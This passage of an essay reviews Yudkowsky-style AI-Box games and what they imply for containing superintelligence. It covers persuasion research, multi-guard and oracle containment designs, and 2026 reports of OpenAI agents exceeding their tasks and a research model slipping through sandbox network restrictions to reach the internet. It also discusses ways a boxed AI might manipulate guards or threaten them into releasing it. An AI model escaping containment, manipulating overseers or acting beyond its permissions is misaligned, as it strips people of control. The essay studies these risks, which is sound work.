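In September 2013, after searching hard for other cases, Tuxedage believed that he and Yudkowsky were the only people who had ever won as the AI. A reader then pointed him to an earlier win by a different player under Yudkowsky's rules, and someone else announced in the same thread that he had beaten a Gatekeeper called DEA7TH over Skype. Other wins have probably gone unnoticed too, since Tuxedage was the most active player in the community and had still missed one.

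Gatekeeper wins are even easier to miss, because nobody finds them surprising. Leaving out the SL4 series of 2002, the AI got out in six of the 13 games described here, or 46%. Two readers of Datawitch's post mentioned in passing that they had each once won as Gatekeeper, and one of them wondered how many others had never bothered to report a win. Adding those two games lowers the figure to 40%. If another 20 Gatekeepers won and told nobody, it would be 17%.

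The players were also self-selected. Playing the AI is exhausting, and several people who did it well came to dislike it. pinkgothic was physically shaking at the end. Tuxedage felt terrible for days after losing to Alexei, and some of the tactics he invented disgusted him. Willing gatekeepers are easier to find. In a thread started by lessdazed, one confident volunteer repeatedly stayed up until two in the morning over about two weeks, waiting for an opponent who never appeared. So the AI parties are mostly people who think they can win or badly want to try, and they can often choose whom they play. A reader of Datawitch's post tried to attract them by offering to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make him release the AI. At those odds, anyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance of beating him should expect to profit, but he predicted that no one would accept.

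Even a complete list of games would not yield one meaningful rate. Some players were strangers and others lived together. Some Gatekeepers stood to lose hundreds of dollars by giving in, while others had nothing at stake. Alexei, unlike most Gatekeepers, could decide what was true in the story.

Most published logs show failed attempts at persuasion, because Gatekeepers who win are happy to show how they resisted, while AI parties who win usually keep the log secret so that they can use the same approach again. Someone who reads only the logs, and not the reported results, may therefore conclude that the game is easier for the Gatekeeper than it is.

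## What the experiments imply for containing a superintelligence

People who apply the games to real AI usually argue that someone who had resolved to keep a pretended AI in its box let it out, and that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than the human who played that AI. They conclude that a human guard who talks to a superintelligence cannot be what keeps it in. Each part of this argument claims somewhat more than the games support.

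### What a Gatekeeper agrees to

Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, argued that the games establish only that Yudkowsky can get someone to post a message saying that they let him out. Timwi reasoned that a boxed AI can do nothing to its guard except talk, whereas Yudkowsky could act against a player who refused him. For example, he could threaten to have the player's family killed, or to tell the player's friends that the player was a rapist. Most people would rather lose a few dollars and post a short message than risk that.

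The protocol forbids such threats, as another LessWrong user pointed out, but the objection is still good without them. A Gatekeeper who gives in loses a small sum and some pride, while a real guard might get everyone killed, so people who would give in during the game might well refuse in reality. But some of the players seem to have been deciding about the imagined AI and not just about the message. SoundLogic's doubts about having released Tuxedage would be odd if only the money had been at stake.

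Timwi also thought the rules made it too easy for the AI party to win. If the AI party may declare that it has produced a cure for cancer, it could presumably declare that it has produced a text that makes the Gatekeeper want to release it. Oscar_Cunningham answered that the AI party should be allowed to produce only what both players agree the AI could produce. A Gatekeeper who doubts that words can take over a mind would not agree that such a text could exist, so the AI party has to find the words itself.

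### Would a superintelligence be more persuasive?

Oscar_Cunningham thought it followed almost automatically that if Yudkowsky can talk his way out of the box, something cleverer than Yudkowsky can too. Timwi countered that humans are far more intelligent than cats, but nobody could take over a cat's mind through a terminal designed for cats. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person and a cat share no language, while a boxed AI and its guard would. But it does show that being much more intelligent than another mind doesn't necessarily let you control it.

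LessWrong users discussing Tuxedage's tactics disagreed about how much a boxed AI could find out about its guard. One argued that it could learn no more than the guard's messages contained, and that the guard could include false details. Another expected this to matter little, because the best techniques would work on almost any trained and competent person. The games cannot settle the question, because every AI party knew what people are like from being human themselves, and several knew their opponents personally.

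Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured how persuasive actual AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes.

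The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

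So systems well short of a superintelligence can already out-persuade very good human persuaders in text. That is much better evidence than the games provide, but it concerns an easier task. The participants had not resolved in advance to keep their opinions, and they lost nothing by changing a number on a scale. Giving to charity did cost them money, but few people see that as a disaster, as a guard might see releasing an AI. A guard could find an AI's arguments much more convincing than a debater's and still refuse to release it.

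The source of the AI's advantage matters for anyone designing a box. The AI systems answered almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A laboratory could impose the same limits on a boxed AI, and they might help a good deal if its main strength is the number of facts it can produce.

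Such constraints would help less against the prisoner Vinge imagined, who thinks a million times faster than its masters. The constrained AI in the experiment spent about 92 seconds on a reply of roughly 50 words. At Vinge's ratio, the prisoner would have almost three years to choose those words. Nobody knows whether three years of thought could make 50 words irresistible. One LessWrong user pointed out that intelligence must stop helping below some length, since even the most convincing one-character message would persuade nobody of much.

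Delay may be a better defence. In the game, if a Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI party can simply announce that the week has passed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives some idea of what a real wait would do. British adults discussed political questions with a language model for two to ten turns. Among those who talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their views remained a month later. Most of the effect had gone, though what remained is a lot for one short chat. The guard would also have to stay away from the AI during the month, or the AI could renew the effect.

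These averages are a poor guide to the unusual person on whom a conversation has an enormous effect, and one such guard is enough for a box to fail. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a possible example. In 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to investigate whether LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, used discriminatory language. While talking to it he began to suspect that it was sentient, and further conversations convinced him. Believing that an AI is sentient is far from releasing it, but pinkgothic's winning appeal relied on that belief, and Lemoine reached it while doing the sort of testing that a boxed AI's guards would do.

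### How a real guard's job differs

In some ways, the Gatekeeper's task is easier than a real guard's would be. He has to hold out for only two hours against another human, while a real guard might have to resist a superintelligence every working day. Suppose a guard gives way in 1% of conversations and has one conversation a day for 250 working days. If the days are independent, his chance of getting through the year without giving way is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. The daily risk could fall if the guard gets better at refusing with practice, or rise if the AI gets better at persuading him.

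The Gatekeeper also loses only if he knowingly lets the AI out. The Gatekeeper who stalled like a bureaucrat won his game even though he had allowed the release of nanobots. A real AI also might not need to persuade the guard. Yudkowsky noted that a night janitor with a mobile phone might be enough in a laboratory with lax security, but he excluded that possibility because he wanted to test a different question.

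Other features make the Gatekeeper's job harder. He has no colleagues and little time to reflect, and the AI party controls the result of any test he proposes. He also has no actual catastrophe to fear, which makes it easier to be curious or kind. We can't weigh all these differences to determine whether the game is harder or easier than reality. A laboratory could give its guards most of what the Gatekeeper lacks and keep conversations short, but they would still face an AI smarter than Yudkowsky.

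After Tuxedage's wins, a LessWrong user sketched a better-designed box. A second guard, unknown to the AI and even to the first guard, would read the transcripts. The guards would take scheduled breaks, and any release would require a compulsory delay. Separate copies of the AI would talk to different guards, and readers would compare the transcripts to catch lies.

Requiring several guards to agree before releasing the AI could make escape less likely, as a rough calculation shows. Yudkowsky got out in three of his five games. If each guard gives way 60% of the time, and three guards must all agree, the AI gets out in 0.6³ of cases, or about 22%. That assumes the guards fail independently, which they won't if the same argument works on all of them. One objector suggested that the AI could also turn the guards against each other by threatening to punish everyone except the one who frees it.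 Another thought that a mind that understands people as mechanisms would see a group as just a slightly larger mechanism. Every Gatekeeper in the documented games decided alone, so the games provide no evidence about whether adding guards would help.

Adding guards doesn't remove a more basic difficulty. One LessWrong commenter argued that developers appoint a guard because they hope to release the AI eventually, so there must be some evidence that would persuade him. The danger, in the commenter's view, is that an AI could get out by meeting the guard's standard without being friendly.

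The boxing proposal needs a guard who refuses an unsafe AI and accepts a safe one. Willpower is not enough for this, because he must also be able to tell them apart. Most of the Gatekeepers set out to refuse whatever happened, and the games tested only whether they could.

### Boxing as one safeguard among several

Academic writers on containment have generally accepted that the human guard is a weak point, but they haven't given up on containment. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, cite Yudkowsky's experiment and two replications as a reason not to rely on human operators, though they mention only that Yudkowsky won, not that he also lost. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can.) They conclude that above some level of intelligence, nobody should have two-way conversations with an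 AGI they don't trust, and that at a higher level still, people should be very careful even with its log files. The games don't show where either level lies.

They focus mainly on early AGIs, which developers will have to test before anyone understands them properly. They want a container with several overlapping layers, so that an AI that gets through one sets off an alarm and still faces the others. They also consider how an AI would respond to the guard's standard. An AGI that knows its developers are testing it will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property they are testing for. The tests that would show whether an AGI is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

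A laboratory could prevent the AI from talking its way out by restricting it to answering a few multiple-choice questions, an idea they take from an earlier paper by Yampolskiy. An answer with four options carries two bits, which leaves little room for an emotional appeal. They consider this effective but say that it would severely limit the AGI's usefulness and make it much harder to study. Posters on the Extropians list had described the same trade-off, in which a perfectly secure AI would be no more useful than a space heater.

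Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* and *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, were both published in 2012. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists the strategies that the two papers discuss. These include physical isolation, limits on what the AI and humans can exchange, regular resets of the AI's memory, a virtual world in which it might reveal hostile intentions before it reaches the real one, and an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. According to the list, even an oracle poses some risk because people have to read its answers.

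Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested building several with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when they all agreed, to make it harder for an oracle to manipulate its readers. He regarded confinement as at best a supplement to giving an AI goals that are compatible with human survival. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed the same problem in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).

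Some people close to Yudkowsky held much the same view. A LessWrong commenter, probably Carl Shulman, wrote that he still supported some kind of boxing, as did nearly everyone he had discussed it with at the Singularity Institute and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He expected it to work better on systems that are only modestly superintelligent, but thought it would take few resources and might help with others too. He thought the game was fun and provided "a bit of evidence", but did not show that boxing was useless. If the commenter was Shulman, he had himself let Yudkowsky out of the box.

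Yudkowsky's later position is fairly close to this. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he wrote that boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs because, as he had argued in 2002, human operators are not secure. Both men therefore think a box may hold a weak system but would probably not hold a very strong one. How useful that is remains in dispute. Boxing could be very valuable if developers can learn enough from a weak boxed AI to make a strong one safe, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

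People who accept that a box might help also disagree about whether to recommend one. In the discussion of Tuxedage's games, one user feared that once people knew precautions existed, they would stop thinking it important to prove that an AI was friendly. Another compared this objection to refusing to wear a seat belt because one ought to drive safely. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats boxing and friendliness as alternatives, but it doesn't address the worry that developers would become complacent, which a chat between two players can't test.

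### What developers actually did

In July 2002 Hales, who doubted that such an AI would ever be in a box, called the scenario "nice as a game". He wanted an AI to be in contact with the world from its first day so that it could learn to be nice. Developers have since followed the first part of this advice by connecting language models to the internet soon after launch, without the models having to persuade anyone.

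By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were searching live US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that some did more than they had been asked to do. In one case, agents took information freely available from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. An AI that can look things up and act on them is more useful than one that can't, and that was reason enough to let it out. An SL4 story had imagined roughly the same motive, giving its boxed AI a crowd of grateful admirers on the lawn.

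OpenAI does confine its models at an earlier stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use them, and further safeguards when they go to the public. As in the original boxing proposal, the company tests a model in confinement before releasing it. But OpenAI builds each model intending to release it, whereas Yudkowsky's Gatekeepers intended to keep the AI confined.

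One of these sandboxes failed in September 2026. A research model was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web during training, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. KSL dates the incident to 2 September, but IANS, which quotes OpenAI's report, gives 20 September.

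Neither account involves persuading a person. The model exploited a technical mistake, which would not have counted as a win under Yudkowsky's protocol. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The game similarly assumes that the box is perfect and only the guard can fail.

This incident is a reason to worry about the hardware and software as well as the guard. It is no evidence that people are hard to persuade, since the model had no guard to talk to and did not need one. Ten years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had suggested looking for such gaps through mock exercises in which a security researcher takes the AI's position and tests what he can do, much as Yudkowsky had taken it to test persuasion. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported finding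 several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.
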